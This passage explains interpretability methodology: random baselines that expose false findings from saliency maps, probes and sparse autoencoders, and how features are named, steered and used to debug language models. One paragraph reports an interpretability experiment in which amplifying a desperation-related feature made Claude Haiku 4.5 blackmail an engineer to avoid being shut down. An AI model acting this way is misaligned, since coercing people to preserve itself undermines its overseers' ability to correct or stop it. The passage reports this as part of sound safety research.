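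Convergence between models could still save work, because researchers who explained a shared feature in one model could look for it in the others. But a feature that is alien to people in one model would be just as alien in every model that shared it.

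## Can interpretability methods tell learned structure from noise?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found activity in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) retells the experiment because methods for analysing neural networks can fail similarly, by returning plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

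The salmon result came from running many tests without correcting for their number. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tests each one separately. At a threshold of p < 0.05, a volume that has nothing to do with the photographs has a 5% chance of passing, so about 500 of 10,000 unrelated volumes will pass. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000005. At that threshold, 10,000 tests produce an average of 0.05 false findings.

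The same thing happens with activations. Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, an older language model, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for patterns of activation that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some patterns passed the 0.05 significance threshold, which requires a correlation of only about 0.11 with 300 sentences. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these weak correlations. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing, and the number of tests doesn't explain that.

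The salmon's brain did not respond to the photographs, but a random network's activations do depend on the text. A review that contains "terrible" produces different activations from one that doesn't, whatever the weights are. The probe can therefore find real information in a random network, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned it. Most of the false findings below come from this kind of mistake, and only a comparison with a random network or a random method can reveal them.

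### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows how much each pixel of an image matters to a network's prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is how much a class's score would change per unit change in each pixel. People often judge these maps by eye, so the map for a photograph of a bird looks right if it highlights the bird.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. They used Inception v3 on ImageNet, and smaller networks on pictures of digits and clothing.

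| Method | How it computes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in the class score per unit change in each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Activations of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their average gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Signs change, outline stays |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by the input | Signs change, outline stays |
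| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | Almost no change |

The last two methods would not help someone find an error in a network, because they produce nearly the same image whether or not the network has learned anything.

Some outlines survive because these methods multiply the gradient by the input. Take four pixels from a picture of a digit, with values 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 0 is the background. If the gradients are 0.3, −0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, the map is 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.2. A random network might give 0, 0, −0.6 and 0.4. The two maps differ in which pixels count for or against the class, but both trace the digit. So for these methods, the rank correlation between the maps stayed high when the researchers ignored signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to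 zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

Convolution can also produce outlines in a gradient map without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active, so it can take at most 2⁹ = 512 values. In a uniform area, the same ReLUs are active everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random. The output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no neural network, also looked strikingly similar to guided backpropagation maps.

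In a second test, the researchers trained one network on the true labels and another on shuffled labels, until the second had memorized more than 95% of its training set. If explanations of diagnoses from CT scans stayed the same when the diagnoses were assigned at random, they could not be about the link between scans and diagnoses. Gradient maps differed substantially between the two networks. Guided backpropagation maps also differed, but the map for the network trained on shuffled labels still marked most of a digit as evidence for the prediction, so someone who saw only that map could easily accept it.

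A method that returned new random noise every time would pass both tests, so passing them is weak evidence that a method works. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps from before and after the weights are randomized, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. The test supports only the conclusion that the maps depend on the weights. We also shouldn't expect a good method to give completely different results for real and random labels. Maennel and colleagues found that the first layer adapts to photographs in much the same way in both cases, and an accurate explanation would reflect that.

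### Probes and random labels for words

Saliency maps describe single predictions, while a probe tests whether activations contain a certain kind of information. A probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret because the probe itself learns from the labels. By Cover's theorem, even a linear probe can fit any labels if it has enough dimensions and few enough examples. Testing on new examples removes much of this problem, but some of it remains in language tasks because new sentences mostly contain words the probe has already seen.

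*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe could achieve by memorizing words. The probes used the activations of ELMo, a language model, to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags applied to each word. A probe that recognizes the word "pizza" can store the answer "noun", even if the activations contain no general information about nouns.

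They therefore made a control task in which every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. If "pizza" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere. Nothing about language predicts these tags, but a probe that memorizes them will be right in new sentences too. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each image had its own random label, so memorizing the training set could not help on the test set. Hewitt and Liang define

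selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained a tenth of a percentage point on the real tags but more than 21 points on the random ones. Its high score on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe could have memorized the tags of most words. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, slightly lowered selectivity. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

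Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. These are the results for linear probes, with the accuracy on random tags calculated from the other two columns:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

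The second layer seems to have learned almost nothing if we look only at real tags, where it beats the untrained network by just 0.3 points. Hewitt and Liang argue that its higher selectivity is evidence of learning, because the layer makes words harder to identify and the probe must rely more on something else to predict their tags. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since 10.5 points of the 10.8-point difference in selectivity come from worse performance on random tags. A layer could gain selectivity simply by losing information about which word it is processing.

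The table also suggests that success on a control task isn't due to the probe alone, since the same kind of probe scored 10.5 points higher on one set of activations than on another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses a prompt to get the answer from a language model. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't contain anything useful for a random task.

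*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations. This reflects both the probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Random tags take many bits to describe even if a large probe eventually predicts them correctly, so researchers don't have to tune the probe to make it selective.

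Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to a correct answer. Copying states from earlier in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but removes any other link between state and label. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for the Llama model tested and 0.263 for the Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

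*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an even clearer separation. Probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even) reached an accuracy of at least 0.9997, while probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences averaged between 0.498 and 0.502. But shuffled labels follow no rule that carries over to new sequences, so even a very powerful probe would score about 0.5 on those sequences. This control can rule out position as an explanation, but unlike random tags for words, it can't measure how much the probe could memorize.

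*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, explains that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe used the relevant structure or something else. Low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers choose in advance what a probe should detect, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own directions, which people or language models name afterwards. This makes it easier with an SAE to see meaning that training did not put there.

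Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia, a family of language models. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In this table, embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model:

| Version | Weights | Input |
|---|---|---|
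| Trained | Trained | Ordinary text |
| Step 0 | Random weights from the start of training | Ordinary text |
| Re-randomized | New random weights with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Ordinary text |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | As above, but with the trained embeddings | Ordinary text |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers each time a token occurs |

They then computed auto-interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where it is active. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. It then used that description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in further passages. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

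For the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of trained and random networks with broadly similar accuracy. In the smallest model, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one.

The noise control had trained weights but scored near chance, while networks with random weights scored well on ordinary text. The score therefore depended more on whether the network received the same input each time a word appeared than on whether it had learned anything.

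### Why random networks give readable features

An SAE can find structure in a random network because random layers preserve some of the structure in their input. If the input x is a sum of a few feature directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, a layer that multiplies x by a matrix W outputs

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …

The directions have changed, but the strengths z₁, z₂ and so on are the same, so just as few of them are active at once. An SAE trained on the output could therefore find features that are active on the same words as before. This argument isn't exact for real transformers, because they also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random network with ReLUs could make its outputs look sparser than its inputs. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve sparse structure or create it.

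The best defence of SAEs against this result is that words really are sparse, since most of them are absent from most sentences, so an SAE that finds a direction for "papers" in a random network has found something real. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may correctly identify a simple computation in such cases. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find anything more in trained networks.

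The scoring method also gives higher scores to features that respond to single words, because these are easy to describe and recognise. But the descriptions can be misleading. In one random network, a feature in layer 20 was active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the feature as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. A reader who saw only this description might think the network had a concept of authority.

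To separate such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t, then

token entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Average entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks. It was usually lower in the random networks, whose features did not become more complex with depth.

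Entropy and auto-interpretability scores together showed a difference that the average score had hidden. The trained network had a distinctive group of features that were high on both measures, while in the random networks, features spread over more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. High entropy alone does not indicate learning, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. Its features were active on many unrelated tokens, and their descriptions did not predict where.

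In other experiments, trained and random networks were easier to tell apart. Heap and colleagues cite work by Bricken and colleagues, in which auto-interpretability scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This fits Heap and colleagues' finding that the gap was larger in the smallest Pythia model. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. In text, a single rare word can be a concept, so a random network that merely passes words along will seem to have meaningful features. But a chess concept such as a fork, where a knight attacks two pieces at once, depends on the relative positions of several pieces, and there is no reason to expect a random network to represent it with its own direction.

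### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. In the "frozen decoder" baseline, the features' directions were random and fixed, while the encoder still learned when each feature should be active. In the "frozen encoder" baseline, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, except for the activity thresholds. In the "soft-frozen decoder" baseline, the directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

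In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 on auto-interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples. The editing test checks whether an edit can change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

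These scores don't all come from the same baseline. The results below are for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
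| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. By the same calculation as in the salmon example, chance alone would produce only one or two significant results in 30 tests. Training the whole SAE therefore helps, though often by only a few points.

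The soft-frozen baseline is also not fully random, because its directions can move far enough from their random starting points to learn a good deal about real features. If r is the random starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the SAE can learn the direction 0.8r + 0.6f, which has a cosine of 0.8 with r and 0.6 with f. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a particular feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any of the 73,728 random directions, but an SAE direction can be useful without matching a feature exactly. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.554.

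The frozen decoder is limited as a baseline in a different way, because its encoder is trained. Auto-interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a feature is active, which the encoder decides, so the frozen encoder is the stricter test for these two measures. About 30% of its features still had auto-interpretability scores above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, and some had descriptions as abstract as expressions about future events and deadlines. Its probing score of 0.638 may be partly due to the number of features, since some of the tens of thousands will correlate with a concept by chance, as some volumes did in the salmon's brain.

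The editing scores from other layers are less informative. The score averages two results, one for changing the chosen fact and one for leaving the others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored about 0.51 and the baselines between 0.49 and 0.51. These scores are all so close to 0.5 that the test could hardly have shown a difference between learned and random parts.

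### When the true features are known

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and made each data point by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. A true feature counted as recovered if the SAE learned a direction close to it.

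When all features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; one type recovered 3 of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which keeps the same number of features active for every data point, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of data points and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common. If these were exactly the most common features, they would account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity, which helps explain how an SAE can reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the features.

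The artificial features were independent, unlike those in real text, and TopK's advantage did not hold on real activations. On Gemma, baselines with frozen parts also came close to trained TopK SAEs. The experiment doesn't measure what share of a real model's features an SAE finds, but it shows that good reconstruction doesn't prove the features are right.

### Explanations as statistical estimates

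Méloux and colleagues propose treating every explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data, with a margin of error and alternatives to rule out. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured its errors. They would then run the same analysis on many randomized networks. If B is the number of randomized networks and k is the number that score at least as high as the real one, then

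p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

They applied this test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomized networks for each. In the first, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. In the second, which used parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

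The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. For this task, the random versions of the model kept the trained embeddings, which alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited the layers with the whole result, although most of it was already present in the embeddings.

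Méloux and colleagues describe a problem that a random baseline can't solve, which is that different explanations of the same network can pass the same test. Suppose a network receives an input X, either 0 or 1, and copies it to two neurons, A and B. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Researchers often test an explanation by switching off everything it leaves out. If they switch off B, the output still equals X, so "the network uses only A" passes. "The network uses only B" passes too, and so does "the network uses both". The first two are equally simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle the question. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 rules out "the network uses only B", because the output becomes 1 even though B is still 0. The matching test on B rules out "the network uses only A". In large networks, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions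 will separate the rival explanations.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as smaller probes and random baselines, are already statistical remedies. This is their response to researchers who would rather wait for better methods than add statistics to the present ones. They exempt exploratory work from the call for added statistics, since it aims to suggest hypotheses rather than test them.

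### What a good random baseline requires

A baseline should randomize what the claim is about and keep everything else the same. To show that a network's later layers learned where cities are, we need to compare them with random layers on top of the trained embeddings, as in the Pythia-160m test. To show that a saliency map reflects the link between images and labels, we need to compare it with one from a network trained on random labels. To show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions, we need to compare them with random directions, using a measure that depends on the directions.

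The random model should also match the trained one in properties that don't reflect learned structure, such as the overall size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that new random weights with the same mean and variance as Pythia's trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than Pythia's original starting weights did. They suspect this is because the overall size of the weights can change a great deal during training. A comparison with the starting weights alone could therefore mistake a difference in size for learned structure.

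Any selection applied to the real results also has to be applied to the baseline. If researchers report the best of 73,728 features, they should compare it with the best of 73,728 random ones, just as Gröger and colleagues took the maximum over layers in their shuffled runs. They also need more than one random network to see how much random scores vary. Baselines need not take much compute. Méloux and colleagues point out that many, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating a layer's activations, don't require retraining the network.

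Finally, the measure must be able to distinguish learned structure from noise. Heap and colleagues' noise control showed that auto-interpretability scores can fall to chance, so random networks did not score highly just because the measure gives every SAE a high score. The editing test on layer 19 of Gemma had no such range of scores. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting the gap between an SAE and a random baseline separately for each measure, instead of a single pass or fail, because an SAE can be much better than the baseline at reconstruction but no better at editing.

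## How does this hinder debugging?

To repair a network, someone has to notice an error, find the feature responsible, work out what it stands for, confirm that it causes the error, change it, and check for side effects. All of this is harder if the network has memorized an individual example or relies on a feature people have no name for.

If a language model keeps mentioning coffee in conversations about other things, its developers can at least notice the error by reading its answers. It is harder to notice that an X-ray classifier relies on traces a hospital's scanner leaves in the images, because the classifier's test answers may all be right.

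### Finding a cause that nobody suspects

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted faults in image classifiers and tested whether saliency maps would reveal them. The maps could show that a classifier relied on the backgrounds of its training images, but they did not reliably reveal wrong training labels. If a network has memorized the label "truck" for a photograph of a ship, the map may highlight the ship without showing that the label was memorized. People asked to judge whether a classifier was defective relied mainly on its predictions, not on the maps.

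Adebayo and colleagues made the test harder in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to rely on planted signals, including a blurred background, and assumed that the person looking for the fault did not know what the signal was. They tested saliency maps, methods that measure a network's sensitivity to a concept the user supplies, and methods that rank training examples by their influence on a prediction. None was effective under these conditions, and signals that are hard to see, such as the blur, were especially difficult to detect. Some saliency maps also highlighted a signal that the network did not use.

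A cause without an obvious name, such as a blurred background, is hard to find because nobody can test a network's sensitivity to it before thinking of it. A saliency map might mark the background, but it won't show whether the network uses the background's colour, contents or sharpness.

### What a feature's name leaves out

The developers with the coffee problem could search the names of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for the word "coffee". Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) did this for the language model Llama 3.1-8B in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, using one SAE with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had named the features based on passages in which they were active, and more than 150 names mentioned coffee.

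Some of the names fit well. A feature in layer 18 called "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. The more closely a sentence related to coffee, the more active the feature was.

A feature in layer 29 called "references to coffee" was active on the token "coff", so it also responded to "coffin". Another, supposedly about Morocco, responded to "morsel" and "morals". A third, called "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was just as active on text about a photographer adjusting a camera's exposure. A person can use names like these to predict a feature's activity in most ordinary text and still be wrong about what it detects.

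Names also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features related to coffee, and Ronge and colleagues chose ten words or phrases to match each name. For example, they chose "WiFi" and "Urban roast bar" for the feature about café culture. If the names had captured the differences, each list would have activated its own feature most strongly, after adjusting for how active each feature generally is. Only two of the five lists did, and chance would give one on average.

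A feature with a poor name may still match a human concept. The feature called "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active on "cup of poison" and "drank poison". "Something a person drinks" might be a better name. It's harder to find a better name for other features, such as one named for climate change that was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

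Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often names fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who plans to use the method where safety depends on it.

### A feature can be active without causing the error

Even an accurate name for a feature describes only when the feature is active. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model refusing harmful requests to explain what further evidence can show. If a layer's activations predict refusals, the layer contains information about refusal, but something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusals. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations affect refusal on the prompts tested. Even then, we don't know what change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had answered.

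Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 describes a simple case of two features that look alike but have different effects. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features in its middle layers were active on the same word, had similar examples, and directly favoured words related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

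The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The first was connected to features for naming colours, and the second to features for writing colours as numerical codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing the second feature made the model give the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when it was suppressed. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer, and converted that feature's position to a score between 0 (always first) and 1 (always last). Random guessing would average 0.5.

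| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Passages where it is most active | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it directly favours | 0.446 |
| Passages, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The ranking was barely better than guessing when it was based only on the passages that people usually use to name features. Adding information about later features helped, but the errors remained large. Ten groups are also too few for precise estimates, and Anthropic describes the work as preliminary.

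The same problem arises with more serious behaviour. In one test scenario, an AI assistant can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do this. The researchers found several features related to desperation in the model. Strengthening one of them made it blackmail the engineer, but strengthening the others had no effect. The feature that caused blackmail was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it.

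### Changing the feature

Once developers have found a feature that affects the output, they can steer the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations:

new activations = old activations + c × feature direction

A positive coefficient c strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Ronge and colleagues steered Llama with several features and recorded how it continued a sentence. The numbers in brackets are the coefficients:

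| Name of the feature | Start of the sentence | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of coffee and related terms | My favorite drink is | margarita | coffee (2) |
| Mentions of tennis and related terms | My favorite sport is | baseball | soccer (1), tennis (2) |
| References to the effects of coffee on health | My favorite drink is | margarita | coffee (5), hot tea (6 and 8) |
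| References to pigeons and airborne topics | An example for a bird is | hummingbird | American robin (2, 5 and 10) |

The coefficient that works for one feature may be too weak or too strong for another. At a coefficient of 8, the feature for coffee's health effects was already beginning to damage the text's grammar. Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to produce chaotic text, and in late layers it had little effect.

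Some of these surprises may be due to chance. Llama generates text partly at random, and the researchers fixed the random seed, so each result shows only one of many possible continuations. A small change in any direction might have turned baseball into soccer. Repeating each test with many seeds, and with random directions of the same size, would show how much of the change comes from the feature.

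### Side effects

Suppressing a feature to fix one behavior can also change the model's output on unrelated topics. Ronge and colleagues suppressed a feature called "references to coffee" in layer 29 and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, the model continued with "coffin". With a steering coefficient of −20, it avoided that word and used related ones such as "casket". Developers who tested this fix only on conversations about drinks would have missed the change.

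Suppressing the exposure feature had a potentially more harmful side effect. The model originally completed a sentence about chemical experiments with a recommendation to wear protective glasses. With the feature suppressed, it completed the sentence with advice to pour chemicals carefully and did not mention glasses.

A general test of ability can miss such changes. Ronge and colleagues discuss earlier work in which researchers at Anthropic steered a model with 29 features. Coefficients between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's score in a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues point out that a feature would also pass this test if steering with it did nothing. Developers therefore have to check both whether the error is gone and whether unrelated answers have changed.

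### When the error is a memorized item

When a model gets a fact wrong, there may be no general feature behind the error. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how the language model Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the recall to a few early layers. These layers combine the tokens of an athlete's name into activations, and a linear probe can read the sport from those activations. But the researchers could not find understandable steps inside the layers.

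They argued that a pure lookup may have no intermediate values that are meaningful to people. If a network computed some property of names halfway through, and this property helped it recall the right sport for many athletes, the property would be a general pattern that also helped with new athletes. If names and sports are paired arbitrarily, no such pattern exists. The network still has to compute something between the name and the sport, but its intermediate values may be mixtures of unrelated names that happen to add up to the right answers. People can still check the result, because the athlete and the sport are both meaningful.

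The construction that Zhang and colleagues used to store arbitrary labels shows why a stored label is also hard to delete. In the earlier example, the inputs 1, 2 and 3 had the labels 1, −1 and 1, and the output weights were 2, −8 and 16. Only the first neuron is active on the first input, so deleting that neuron reduces the output for this input to zero. The output for the second input changes from −1 to −4, which still has the right sign. But the output for the third changes from 1 to −4, so the network mislabels it. The other weights had compensated for the first neuron's effect on the later inputs, so no neuron stored only the first label. Trained networks may store labels differently, but they also share weights between examples.

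Some memorized items do depend on only a few neurons. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini et al., 2023) found that image classifiers often relied on about five neurons or channels to remember an unusual example. These were spread over several layers and were not generally in the last ones. The paper also introduced a form of dropout that directs memorization to neurons chosen in advance. Switching those neurons off after training reduced accuracy on memorized examples from 100% to 3%. Developers have to plan for this before training, so it can't repair an existing network.

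Finding where a language model stores a fact doesn't necessarily show where to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers that seemed most important for recalling a fact with the layers where editing it worked best. A layer's apparent importance for recall was almost no help in predicting how well editing there would work. One possible reason is that a later layer can overwrite a fact without having stored it.

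Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, removed memorized text without locating each item. They measured how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in different directions. The average curvature is high in directions that matter for many inputs and low in directions that matter for only a few memorized passages. Removing the low-curvature parts of the weights greatly reduced recitation of memorized text. Logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied passage largely survived, but arithmetic and recall of facts got worse. So weights that seem to serve only a few examples can also support abilities the developers want to keep.

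### Repairing a network without naming the feature

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish between identifying a feature and interpreting it. Researchers can specify which direction to change using only a layer and a feature number. They can then measure when the feature is active and what happens when they alter it, without having a word for what it represents.

A name is still useful because it leads to predictions that researchers can test on inputs they did not use to choose the name. They need inputs for which the likely explanations predict different responses. For example, a feature for the concept of coffee and a feature for the token "coff" could both respond to "coffee", so even thousands of sentences containing that word would not show researchers which one they had found. The concept feature should respond to "espresso" but not to "coffin", while the token feature should do the reverse.

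Ronge and colleagues argue that researchers should pay more attention to a feature's effects on the output than to the inputs that activate it. They compare this to drug approval, which requires evidence of benefits and side effects in patients but not a complete account of what the drug does in the body. They also cite earlier results from Anthropic, in which an estimate of a feature's contribution to the output predicted the effect of removing the feature better than its activity did.

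The drug comparison has limits, because a trial covers only the conditions it includes. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. The difference appears only when someone brings a magnet near. A feature could likewise have an effect that appears only when an unusual prompt triggers it. So testing a feature without a name for it can support a repair for the conditions tested, but it gives developers less help than a name would in deciding what else to test.

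### Turning activations into text

Some newer tools describe activations directly in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. The first receives a vector of activations h and writes a description. The second sees only the description and produces a vector h′. Training reduces

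reconstruction error = average of ‖h − h′‖²

The first model must therefore put information about the activations into words. The researchers started by training both models on ordinary summaries of the text that produced the activations. These summaries alone accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to 60% to 80%.

The tool helped find a likely cause of an error in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian before the question contained any plausible hint of it. A later mention of vodka looked like a possible cause, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated a question into English but left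 the answer in the original language, and then found such examples. Retraining without them would directly test whether they caused the error.

In this case, the developers needed to know what was wrong with the data more than they needed a precise definition of a feature. Adebayo and colleagues had found that ranking training examples did not reliably reveal an unknown fault. The descriptions gave the developers ideas of what to search for, which made the training data much easier to check.

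The descriptions also contain false statements. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text did not mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text against the text itself, but they had no such check for claims about what the model was thinking. They recommend using the descriptions to suggest explanations and then testing those explanations with other methods.

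One such method is to edit the description. When Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations changed the rhyme about half the time. The descriptions therefore contain some information that affects the output, but editing them doesn't control it precisely.

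A description in words may also leave out features that people have no words for. The tool does not seem to include these features in a hidden code, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced reconstruction accuracy. The 20% to 40% of the variation that the reconstruction misses could include unfamiliar features or details that the model never uses, and the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish between the two.

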